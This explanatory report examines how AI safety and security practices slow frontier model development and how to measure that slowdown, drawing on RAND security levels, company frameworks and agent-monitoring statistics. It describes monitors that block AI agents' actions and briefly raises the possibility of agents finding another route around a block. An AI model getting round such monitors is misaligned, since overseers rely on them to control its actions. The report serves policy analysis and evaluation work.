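# How much safety and security practices slow AI development

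## Safety and security practices and the ways they cost time

Companies that build advanced AI models use safety practices, such as testing a model before release or monitoring its behavior, to stop AI systems from causing harm. They use security practices, such as closing off a network or vetting staff, to stop people from stealing or tampering with models, code, data or research ideas. Both kinds of practice take staff time and computing power, and AI companies often say that the strictest ones would slow their work. A practice slows development if a developer reaches a given level of AI capability later than it would have without the practice.

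### How developers make a frontier model

Frontier models are those that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. Developing one begins with research experiments, in which staff train many smaller models to learn which designs, data and settings are worth using at full size. The next stage is pre-training, in which the model learns from an enormous body of text, images or audio. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Pre-training produces model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it.

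Post-training turns this raw model into a useful one. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to success. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. They then build the model into a product and release it to their own staff, customers or both.

Few developers publish how long each stage of development takes. An exception is *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models by a team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Because pre-training uses most of the computing power, the team made its main decisions beforehand, using small experiments. Post-training of the largest model took 13.3 days, with 4.7 days of reinforcement learning and 8.6 days of further training on worked demonstrations. The team tested throughout and checked safety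 at the end. These figures count only the time when training was running, not the gaps between stages, when staff prepared data, ran comparison experiments or waited for chips. A rule about approvals or file transfers would probably cause much of its delay in those gaps.

Training the final, released model uses a small part of a developer's research computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. They estimated the share at 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. These estimates have wide error bars, but logs from a single project, the speech model Moshi, show a similar pattern. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) attributes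 71% of that project's computing to design and tuning and less than 4% to training the final models. A practice that slightly slows every experiment therefore affects far more of the work than one that applies only to the final run.

The final training run can still determine the development schedule. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that pre-training needs months of planning and reserved hardware, so a developer that misses its reserved time could lose more time than the original delay.

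### Where the practices touch the work

Network isolation and insider-threat controls can apply from the first experiment onwards. The strictest form of isolation is an air gap, which completely separates a network from the internet and from less trusted networks. A milder form is an egress limit, which caps how much data can leave a protected network in a given time. The amount of work isolated matters as much as the strictness of the isolation. A developer might isolate only the machines that hold the weights, or it might put development, training and internal use all behind an air gap, as *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes. Insider-threat controls guard against theft or sabotage by people with legitimate access. They include vetting, need-to-know rules and two-person approval, and they affect whom a company can hire and which colleagues can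 discuss a result.

Developers run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, during training and again before release. In a staged release, the developer first gives the model to few users or for few uses, then widens access as evidence comes in. Delaying outside customers' access to a trained model does little to slow development, but holding the model back from the company's own researchers may delay the next one, because developers use their own models to do research. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every workday of human labour.

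Monitoring means watching what models do while they run, and it can apply to almost every stage of development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes strengthening the company's monitoring and containment across all stages of training. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the new monitoring covers every use of a model named Astra, as well as training and evaluations in which the more capable models use tools.

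### RAND's five security levels

People usually describe how well a developer protects its model weights using a scale of security levels (SLs) from the research organisation RAND (2024). *Securing AI Model Weights*, the report that set out the scale, drew on interviews with more than thirty experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. Each level describes the attackers a system should be able to stop, and RAND lists the measures it considers the minimum to reach it. The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL3 has also taken all the measures in SL1 and SL2.

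| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | One of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Staff log in with more than a password |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights stay on servers and never on staff members' own devices |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Staff work with the weights only through software that makes copying harder |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave the weight store |
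| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights sit on a completely isolated network, except for production use |

The lower of RAND's security levels (SLs) consist largely of ordinary good practice. RAND warns that SL4 requires "significantly more compromises on productivity, convenience, and efficiency" than the levels below it. In 2024 it judged that SL5 was not yet possible and expected some of the measures to take years.

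RAND did not estimate how much security measures would reduce productivity, and its experts disagreed most about the measures likely to reduce it most. Some thought weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Some considered capping the flow of data a very useful protection that would place little burden on legitimate work, while others expected it to severely harm that work and provide little protection.

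The scale also covers only theft of weights, and RAND's research environment covers work on large trained models but not research on smaller ones. Many of a developer's experiments could therefore continue much as before. Research ideas are harder to protect than weights because an engineer can memorize a model's design, and many more people need to know it. An estimate of how much "strong security" slows development means little unless it is clear whether the company is protecting its weights, its research ideas, or both.

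### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy linking a model's capabilities to the safeguards it should have. A typical framework names a threshold, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and sets out how the company will test for that ability and what it will do once a model has it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve frameworks included safeguards for deployment, and eleven included security for model weights. Eight gave conditions for halting development, the provision that most directly affects the pace of development. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

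Some frameworks use RAND's security levels (SLs). Google DeepMind, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), recommends roughly SL2 for its first threshold on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It considers higher levels, with "the resulting costs to innovation", probably unwarranted there. It recommends SL4 for a first level of automated machine-learning research, but adds that the whole field must adopt this. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) likewise recommends that the industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4 once models can automate AI research or replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic declines to promise this level of security alone.

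That reluctance makes the size of the slowdown important, because a company that expects its rivals to skip a safety measure will consider how much the measure would slow its own development. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to put protections in place while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote into its framework that it "may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as Fortune (2025) reported. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic undertakes to try to match a rival's more effective safeguards if it can do so at comparable cost. The behaviour of rivals is a poor reason to skip a measure that delays a model by a week, but a serious reason to skip one that delays it by a year.

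### Four forms of cost

Safety and security practices can slow development in four ways. The first is set-up, the one-time work and delay of putting a practice in place. The second is running overhead, the share of staff time or computing power the practice uses while it is in force. Third, a practice can hold up a step on the critical path, the chain of steps that determines the finishing date, which delays every later step on that chain. Fourth, it can remove an option, such as using a particular tool or hiring a particular person.

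Suppose a company plans to make a model in 40 weeks, with 24 weeks of experiments, 10 of pre-training, 4 of reinforcement learning and 2 of testing. It decides to cut its research computers off from the internet. Ten network engineers spend six weeks building the new network alongside the old one, and switching over then shuts the computers down for a week. The set-up takes 60 engineer-weeks of work but causes only one week of delay. From then on, each researcher spends two hours of a 40-hour week passing files through a checkpoint, an ongoing overhead of 5%. The researchers also lose a coding assistant that runs on another firm's servers, which lengthens the experiments from 24 weeks to 27. The overhead extends those 27 weeks to about 28.4. Finally, a second person has to approve the training code before pre-training can start, which takes a week and leaves the chips idle.

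The model arrives after 46.4 weeks, which is 16% late. About half of the delay comes from losing the coding assistant, and no budget or time sheet would record that loss. The approval would not have added any delay if the reviewer could have done the same work during the last week of experiments, because pre-training would then have started a week sooner.

Real cases show the same kinds of slowdown, though seldom with a figure in weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described the safeguards it announced in August 2026 as having "required substantial engineering work", but OpenAI gave no figure for this set-up work. It did give one for the running overhead of its monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The overhead must be a smaller share of all the company's computing. The K2-Horizon team trained five specialist versions of its largest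 model in parallel before merging them. A check on one of the specialists that trained more quickly might not have delayed the project, while a check on the merged model would have held up all of it.

In *Security*, Thiergart (2025) focused mainly on the options developers would lose under the strictest government-style protection. She argued that many technical staff at US developers are not US citizens and that security clearances take too long for the industry. She also thought that few leading engineers would agree to move to a remote data centre. She works closely with the companies, but these are her judgements, and she offered no measurements of the delay.

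### What does not count as lost speed

A practice can be expensive without slowing development. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate a breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024. Spending on a practice delays development when it displaces something on the critical path, such as chips or staff that the company could not get by spending more.

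*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) distinguishes slower development from less service for customers. Its reference case gives 50% of computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Suppose a company doubles the safety share to 10%. If the extra five percentage points come from customers, they get less service but new capabilities still arrive on their original dates. If the points come from capability research, it loses a tenth of its computing power and frontier development slows. Similarly, a late public release costs revenue but doesn't slow development unless the company needed that revenue to pay for its next model.

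Safety practices can also reduce a model's capability without changing the schedule. Developers sometimes remove dangerous knowledge from training data or add filters that block harmful requests, and either step may make a model less useful for legitimate biology or security work. This loss counts as a slowdown only if the missing ability was part of the developer's target, in which case the estimate should include the time needed to recover it.

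## How to measure a slowdown

To measure how much a practice slows development, an evaluator picks an outcome to count, works out what it would have been without the practice, and chooses a study design that can compare the outcome with and without the practice. The evaluator then checks whether the delayed step is on the critical path.

### Outcome and comparison

A useful outcome measure tracks something that the practice could plausibly change and that the company can easily record. For a rule about approvals or file transfers, that might be experiments finished per week. The job scheduling system already records this, but researchers can raise the number by running smaller experiments. Time from idea to result is harder to manipulate and includes the waits between steps, but someone has to log when each idea arose. For tests before release, the natural measure is the time from trained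 model to release. The evaluator needs to record release to the company's own researchers separately from release to the public, because only the first is likely to affect work on the next model.

Lines of code are a convenient measure of output, but they can mislead. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, suggests this is partly because AI may use more lines for the same function, and because staff now produce tools they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. Measured in lines of code, a security rule that stopped staff from writing such tools would seem to cause a large slowdown, even though it would slow the research very little.

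A slowdown is hard to measure because nobody can observe how fast development would have gone without the practice. Last year's pace is a poor substitute because other changes also affect speed. A team that gets tighter controls and a better coding model in the same month may speed up and still be slower than it would have been with the model alone. The evaluator also has to specify what would replace the practice. A company that dropped two-person approval would probably keep one-person approval, so the rule adds only the time the second approval takes. Without the practice, development might also lose time to a theft or accident that the practice would have prevented.

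### Random assignment and METR's trial of coding tools

Random assignment uses chance to decide which tasks or teams must follow a safety or security practice. Any other differences between the two groups are then due to chance, and a large enough sample makes them small. The most instructive example tested AI coding tools instead of a security measure. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR had 16 experienced developers do 246 tasks on their own mature software projects. After the developers described each task, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for it, and the developers recorded how long it took.

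Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when METR allowed them to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Before starting, they had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them about 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of almost 40%.

The developers therefore got the direction of the effect wrong for work they had just done. An employee who estimates how much a security rule slows them down makes the same kind of comparison, between how long a job took and how long it would have taken without the rule. Employees' estimates may be off by a different amount, since Kwa attributes part of the developers' error to inexperience with the tools.

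Other surveys give similar grounds for caution. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, and cited METR's findings as one reason. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is more sceptical and argues for credible internal measurements. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and concluded that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative.

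Records of the work can contradict what people feel. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes a 2025 survey in which most developers felt that AI had boosted them. Logs from the analytics firm Faros AI showed that the time their code spent in review had risen steeply. Surveys could also overstate or understate how much security practices slow people down. A login prompt irritates people every day but takes only seconds, while a ban on a tool may delay work by weeks, which staff stop noticing once they have found another way to work.

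METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI now cut the original developers' time by 18%, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more, and the new developers' time by 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these results very weak evidence, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks for this reason, and one finished none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. Some developers ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its raw numbers, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the trial method unreliable.

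A trial of a security control could miss some of the largest delays, because researchers who expect the control to hold up an urgent project will try to keep that project out of the trial. The control can also slow the comparison group if colleagues neglect that group's work to approve the other group's experiments. The difference between the groups then understates the slowdown. Random assignment doesn't work for a control that covers the whole company at once, such as a single air gap around all research.

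### Three other designs

A company that has decided to introduce a control everywhere can still randomise the order in which teams adopt it. Suppose it has 12 research teams and moves two onto a restricted network each month. In the third month, six teams are on the new network, and the other six show the effect of anything else that changed that month, such as a better model becoming available. The evaluator can also compare each team's work before and after its move. Security staff may accept this approach more readily than a trial that leaves some teams unprotected permanently.

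Managers can easily bias a staggered rollout by starting with the teams that are most willing or least busy. Even if the order is random, the first teams run into faults in the new practice that engineers fix before the last teams join. A single average would blend a large early slowdown with a small lasting one, so evaluators should report the slowdown by the number of weeks since a team joined. Once every team has joined, no comparison group remains, so the design measures long-term slowdowns poorly.

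Before-and-after comparison with an unaffected group can be used on events that have already happened. Suppose a team finished 40 experiments a week before a control was introduced and 42 afterwards, while a similar team without the control went from 40 to 50 over the same period. If the first team would otherwise have kept up, the control reduced its experiments by 16%. That assumption may be wrong, because companies tend to put the tightest security around their most valuable project, which also gets the best staff and the most chips. Several months of earlier records can show whether the two teams were already drifting apart, which would make them a poor comparison. Researchers have used a before-and-after design to study security rules for work on dangerous pathogens, a case covered under "Vetting staff, dividing information and watching insiders".

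Leaving out a comparison group unaffected by the practice is particularly risky in AI, because the pace of development keeps changing. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested several trend lines by how well each predicted data not used to fit it. Three of its four measures of capability showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models. A company that tightened its security just as those models arrived could have wrongly concluded that the tighter security had sped up its work.

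The fourth design uses system logs. Approval and access systems record the time of each request, the time of the answer and any refusal. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) summarises figures of this kind that Anthropic has published for its AI agents. In August 2026, a monitor that checks actions before they happen covered more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system, which examines finished work, flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week and passed roughly 50 to human reviewers.

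Logs cover every case, do not depend on anyone's memory and can record delays of a few minutes that a trial would miss. However, a count of blocked requests does not measure delay. Anthropic's rate implies more than 20,000 blocks in the month, but does not show whether an agent found another route in seconds or a researcher lost a day. Waiting times can overstate the slowdown if people do other useful work while they wait. Logs also omit requests that staff never make because they expect a refusal. Interviewing a random sample of people soon after a block or a long wait would fill some of these gaps.

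### A trial inside an AI company

Suppose a company wants to know how much it would slow its work to require a second person's approval before any large experiment starts. Researchers currently launch these experiments alone. In the trial, each researcher enters a description of the experiment and its expected duration, and the launch system then randomly assigns whether it needs approval. Experiments that skip approval follow the existing rule, so the trial doesn't weaken anyone's protection. The system includes every large launch automatically, so researchers can't keep tasks out of the trial as METR's developers did. They could still split an experiment into pieces too small to count, so the company should log small launches too.

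The main outcome is the time from launch request to usable result. The company also records how many hours the approvers spend, since they would otherwise spend those hours on other work.

The number of experiments it needs depends on how much their durations vary. METR's second trial offers a rough guide. Taken together, the intervals for its two groups of developers imply a standard error of about 5.8% from some 800 tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real slowdown at the usual 5% level of significance, the slowdown has to be about 2.8 times the standard error. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, which gives

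N ≈ 800 × (2.8 × 0.058 ÷ ln(1 + s))²

where N is the number of experiments, s is the slowdown as a fraction and ln is the natural logarithm. The last column below assumes 100 researchers who each finish two experiments a week.

| Slowdown to detect | Experiments needed | Length of trial |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | about 640 | 3 weeks |
| 10% | about 2,300 | 12 weeks |
| 5% | about 8,900 | 44 weeks |

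A 12-week trial is practical, but a 44-week trial is much less so because the company's models, staff and tools would change a great deal in that time. Logs are a better way to measure an overhead of 5%, such as the two hours a week that researchers spent on file transfers in the earlier example. These numbers are only a starting point, because METR measured working time on software tasks. The time an experiment takes from request to result includes queues for chips, so it may vary more. The company should redo the calculation with its own past launches. It would need fewer experiments if it adjusted for the durations that researchers predicted.

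Some controls, such as a separate network, cannot apply to one experiment and not the next. The company would have to randomise whole teams instead, which takes far more people because experiments by the same team resemble each other. If 5% of the variation in duration is between teams, detecting a 10% slowdown takes nearly 120 teams, however many experiments each one finishes. Few companies have that many research teams. Staggering the introduction of the control takes fewer teams, because it also compares each team with its own past.

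### Checking the critical path

A trial might show that experiments take 10% longer, but the next model will not necessarily arrive 10% later. In computing, Amdahl's law states that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit its overall pace. The same thing happened at Anthropic, where human review became a bottleneck once Claude was producing much more code. A control that takes an hour from each reviewer could therefore delay a great deal of work, while the same control applied to engineers may cause no delay if their code would have spent that hour waiting for review anyway.

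To check this, the evaluator can list the steps of the company's last model project with their dates and find out what each step was waiting for. The evaluator can then ask whether the next step could have started a week sooner if the slowed step had ended a week sooner. The evaluator should repeat this check with the delay added, because a step with two weeks to spare will hold up the project if a practice delays it by three.

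Experts disagree widely about how much faster staff would speed up AI development. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineers 1.6 times as fast speeds up AI progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.2. The effect is smaller because engineering is only part of the labour, experiments also need computing power, and some progress comes from larger training runs and more data. Kwa guesses that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive for overall progress to double. Redwood Research estimates around five times, and quotes an Anthropic estimate that it interprets as roughly forty times. An evaluator who accepts the last figure will consider almost any overhead on staff time harmless. "Turning the costs into months of delay" covers how to convert lost staff time into slower development.

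### How companies measure their own pace

Showing that a practice slowed a whole company requires a baseline for how fast the company was moving. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measures: how much AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators the access they need to verify such figures.

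IT之家 reports that, for the first measure, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 internal records and messages. Claude analyzed how staff and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the AI's share. By this method, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that it did most of a task from high-level instructions while a human supervised. Because one Claude model graded the work of others, an outside party or another company's model should check the figure.

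Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic's view that computing power is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI development. In one week of July, safety research used 6% of the computing power that Anthropic spent on AI research and development, according to 박정환 (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*. Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less computing power than frontier training, so this share does not reflect the whole effort. None of Anthropic's three measures of development speed gives the calendar time it needs to reach a given capability. They are more useful for explaining why the pace changed, since a company might speed up because its AI does more of the research, whatever its security rules.

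METR tried to measure the results themselves by examining Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its previous pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that adding Anthropic's recent unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

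That uncertainty is probably far larger than the slowdown from most individual practices. If a practice made development 10% slower, an acceleration of 2.0 would become 1.8, a change too small to detect when the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9. Trends in a company's overall capability can therefore reveal only a very large slowdown. Measuring smaller slowdowns requires studies of teams, tasks and logs.

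Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better), may be a more precise yardstick. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's internal figures and argued that developers should adopt perplexity as a shared measure. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responded in December with Anthropic's own curve. Kaplan considers perplexity an excellent research tool, partly because it helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. But he objects to basing a limit on development on it, arguing that it misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

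Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives some evidence of how much progress perplexity leaves out. It compares open models whose underlying pre-trained models had the same perplexity. Their scores on an index of many benchmarks still rose 52% as fast as the trend for the best open models (interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading closed models. If it does, a perplexity curve could show a delay in pre-training caused by a security rule, but not a slowdown in reinforcement learning caused by a monitoring system.

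### Four grades of evidence

Studies of slowdowns vary so much in quality that each estimate needs one of four grades describing the evidence behind it.

| Grade | Basis | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | Someone recorded the quantity itself | METR's finding that tasks took 19% longer with AI tools |
| Engineering estimate | A calculation from recorded quantities and stated assumptions | Kwa's estimate that Anthropic's researchers became about 2.8 times as productive |
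| Expert judgement | The opinion of people who know the work | Thiergart's view that security clearances take too long for the AI industry |
| Bare assertion | A claim without a stated method or evidence | OpenAI's statement that its August 2026 safeguards took substantial engineering work |

An engineering estimate is useful because readers can change its assumptions. Kwa starts from the eightfold rise in code and assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding. In a standard economic model, research output then rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. If they spent 30% of their time coding, the factor falls to about 1.9. Kwa says that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

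Staff surveys count as expert judgement, even when they produce an exact number. Asking more people reduces random error, but it does not correct a mistake that most of them share, like the one METR's developers made.

A figure that combines several steps takes the grade of the weakest step. For example, Anthropic's block rate is measured. If each block took up ten minutes of work time, the blocks in August 2026 would have taken up about 3,500 hours. That total is an engineering estimate if the ten-minute figure comes from a sample of logs, and expert judgement if it comes from a manager's guess.

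A figure can have a high grade and still not be relevant. METR's 19% is the best-measured number in this section, but it applies to the tools of early 2025. Within a year, METR believed that newer tools were probably making developers faster.

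## What AI companies say the slowdown is, and on what evidence

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to hold back training and release until it had the safeguards that a model's capabilities called for. The commitment had been in earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's frontier safety framework. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version according to Williams and Freund, argued that the strictest of those safeguards would have delayed Anthropic's development for too long, and he gave a rough estimate of the delay.

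### Karnofsky's argument

The old policy implied that Anthropic would protect its weights against state-backed attackers once its models could dramatically accelerate AI research or substantially help state weapons programmes. Anthropic's leadership thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach those thresholds within about two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready by then unless the company paused development, potentially for years, or prioritised security so heavily that the effect would be similar. He also argued that if weights became a top target for the best-resourced states, stopping them would require extreme measures, which seemed to him incompatible in the near term with being a "high-velocity AI development company".

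He is making two separate claims. The pause is the time a company spends waiting for protection it has not finished building. The remark about high velocity concerns the overhead and lost options that would remain once that protection was in place. A company could need years to set up its defences and then work at nearly full speed, or set them up quickly and work slowly from then on.

The length of the pause depends on two quantities:

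pause = S − T (or zero, if S is less than T)

where S is the time needed to build the protection and T is the time before the models need it. With T at two years, an S of two and a half years means a pause of six months, while an S of five years means a pause of three years. Karnofsky gave a rough figure for T but none for S, so the word "potentially" covers a very wide range. The formula also assumes that the company starts building at once and takes no staff or chips away from its research to do so.

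One of his examples of giving security extreme priority was deploying models only in very limited settings, which would mainly reduce Anthropic's revenue rather than slow development.

As evidence, Karnofsky cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. This supports the view that a company could not reach SL5 quickly by itself, but it does not quantify the pause or any loss of speed. The judgement was also nearly two years old when Karnofsky cited it, and AI tools had made software engineering much faster in the meantime, though they will have helped less with new security hardware and with vetting staff.

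The security level that RAND called impossible, SL5, is higher than the one Anthropic gave up promising. Anthropic asks the industry only for SL4 at the thresholds in question, and Williams and Freund treat the old policy's standard against state-level theft as SL4 too. RAND expected SL4 to hurt productivity but did not call it impossible, so the evidence about SL5 does little to show that SL4 would require a pause of years.

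The remaining evidence is Karnofsky's own knowledge of how Anthropic's preparations were going. He says that the goals for the next level were daunting and abstract, and that staff could either gamble on ambitious projects that would probably waste a lot of effort, or improve security bit by bit and hope that the requirement did not arrive soon. His account is useful because he was close to the work, but it suggests that Anthropic had no plan detailed enough for anyone to calculate a finishing date. An engineering estimate would list the missing measures, how many months each would take, and which depended on others.

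### The safeguards Anthropic already has

Anthropic (2026) gave a much more favourable account of the safeguards it had already put in place. In May 2025 it activated a set called ASL-3, which includes security controls on model weights and filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic wrote that it had managed this alone and "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", but that this might not remain true at higher levels.

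Anthropic gave no figure for these costs, and it had narrowed the security standard just before meeting it. On 14 May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders compromised by a state, from the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop. It argued that few employees would be capable of stealing a model and that those few did not significantly affect the risks that ASL-3 addresses. Karnofsky adds that stopping technically skilled employees with authorised access to the weights would have been unrealistic in the time available. The "reasonable costs" therefore exclude protection against these insiders, which is one of the harder parts of security, and are a poor guide to the cost of RAND's SL3, which does cover insiders.

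Karnofsky describes some of the work that the filters required. Engineers had to build them into the systems that serve customers and keep them working as those systems changed. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decided who should be exempt and made sure that partner companies ran the same filters. This took help from busy people in many departments, and Karnofsky is unsure whether it was worth the energy. Most of the work concerned products, so it would have slowed the next model only to the extent that it took people away from work on that model.

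### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Anthropic's main stated reason for the new policy is competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor also reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no AI company can slow down alone without regulators stepping in. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which it pauses and less careful developers set the pace, has "not yet arisen". Its argument is therefore a forecast, and its strength depends heavily on how large the slowdown would be.

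Suppose a company is three months ahead of a rival that otherwise moves at the same pace. If security makes the company's development take 10% longer, the rival catches up after 33 months, so the company has that long to persuade governments to bind the rival to the same rules. If security makes development take 50% longer, the company has only nine months. Anthropic's reasoning is much stronger in the second case, but the policy contains no estimate that shows which case applies.

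All three companies discussed here account for rivals' actions in their frameworks. The first version of Anthropic's policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this to cover any rival that was passing, or about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could weaken if others did not match them, but under the third version it starts from weaker safeguards that it will strengthen if others adopt the stronger ones or if it has a clear lead.

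Anthropic's current policy describes three situations. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. It makes a similar promise if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make that argument too. If a single competitor has a better safeguard, Anthropic promises to try to match it but does not commit to any delay. "Highly capable" means, roughly, that the model could replace the company's entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the policy does not cover.

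Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements in response to a rival's release only if it meets four conditions. It must rigorously confirm that the rival lacks comparable safeguards, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote in the 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Unlike OpenAI's framework, that clause sets no minimum level for the company's own safeguards.

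These clauses are evidence that the companies expect safeguards to put them at a disadvantage, but they contain no estimate of how large it would be. OpenAI's clause lets the company relax a safeguard based on a rival's conduct and the resulting risk, whether or not the safeguard is slow or expensive. Anthropic's promise to match better safeguards depends on cost, so an outsider would need to know what the safeguard cost each company to check whether Anthropic had kept its promise.

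### Anthropic's share prospectus

Anthropic made a more concrete claim in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with US regulators on 26 October before selling shares to the public. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed pre-training a new frontier base model for over a month while it strengthened its safeguards against theft of model weights.

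The disclosure is much better evidence than a forecast, because a company can measure this kind of delay from its own calendar and risks legal action if it misleads investors about something that has already happened. But it doesn't show how much later the finished model arrived. A month is about 11% of the 40-week project in the earlier example, and the model would have arrived a full month late if pre-training was on the critical path and nothing made up the time. The true delay would be smaller if researchers used the month to improve the model's design, or larger if the company missed a slot on reserved hardware. Setting up the safeguards is also a one-time delay, so if they protect four successive models, it averages about a week per model.

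The month shows that Anthropic was willing to delay a frontier model for security, either before it dropped its promise to pause or within eight months afterward. It does not test Karnofsky's forecast, because strengthening some safeguards is a much smaller job than keeping out the most capable states.

EconoTimes also reports a warning in the prospectus that safety measures may slow Anthropic's progress against competitors and affect its revenue. This is weaker evidence, because companies list anything that might go wrong to protect themselves from lawsuits. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts more than 90 pages of such risks, about a third of the document. One is the opposite problem, that model capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Both warnings can be true, and neither includes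 a figure.

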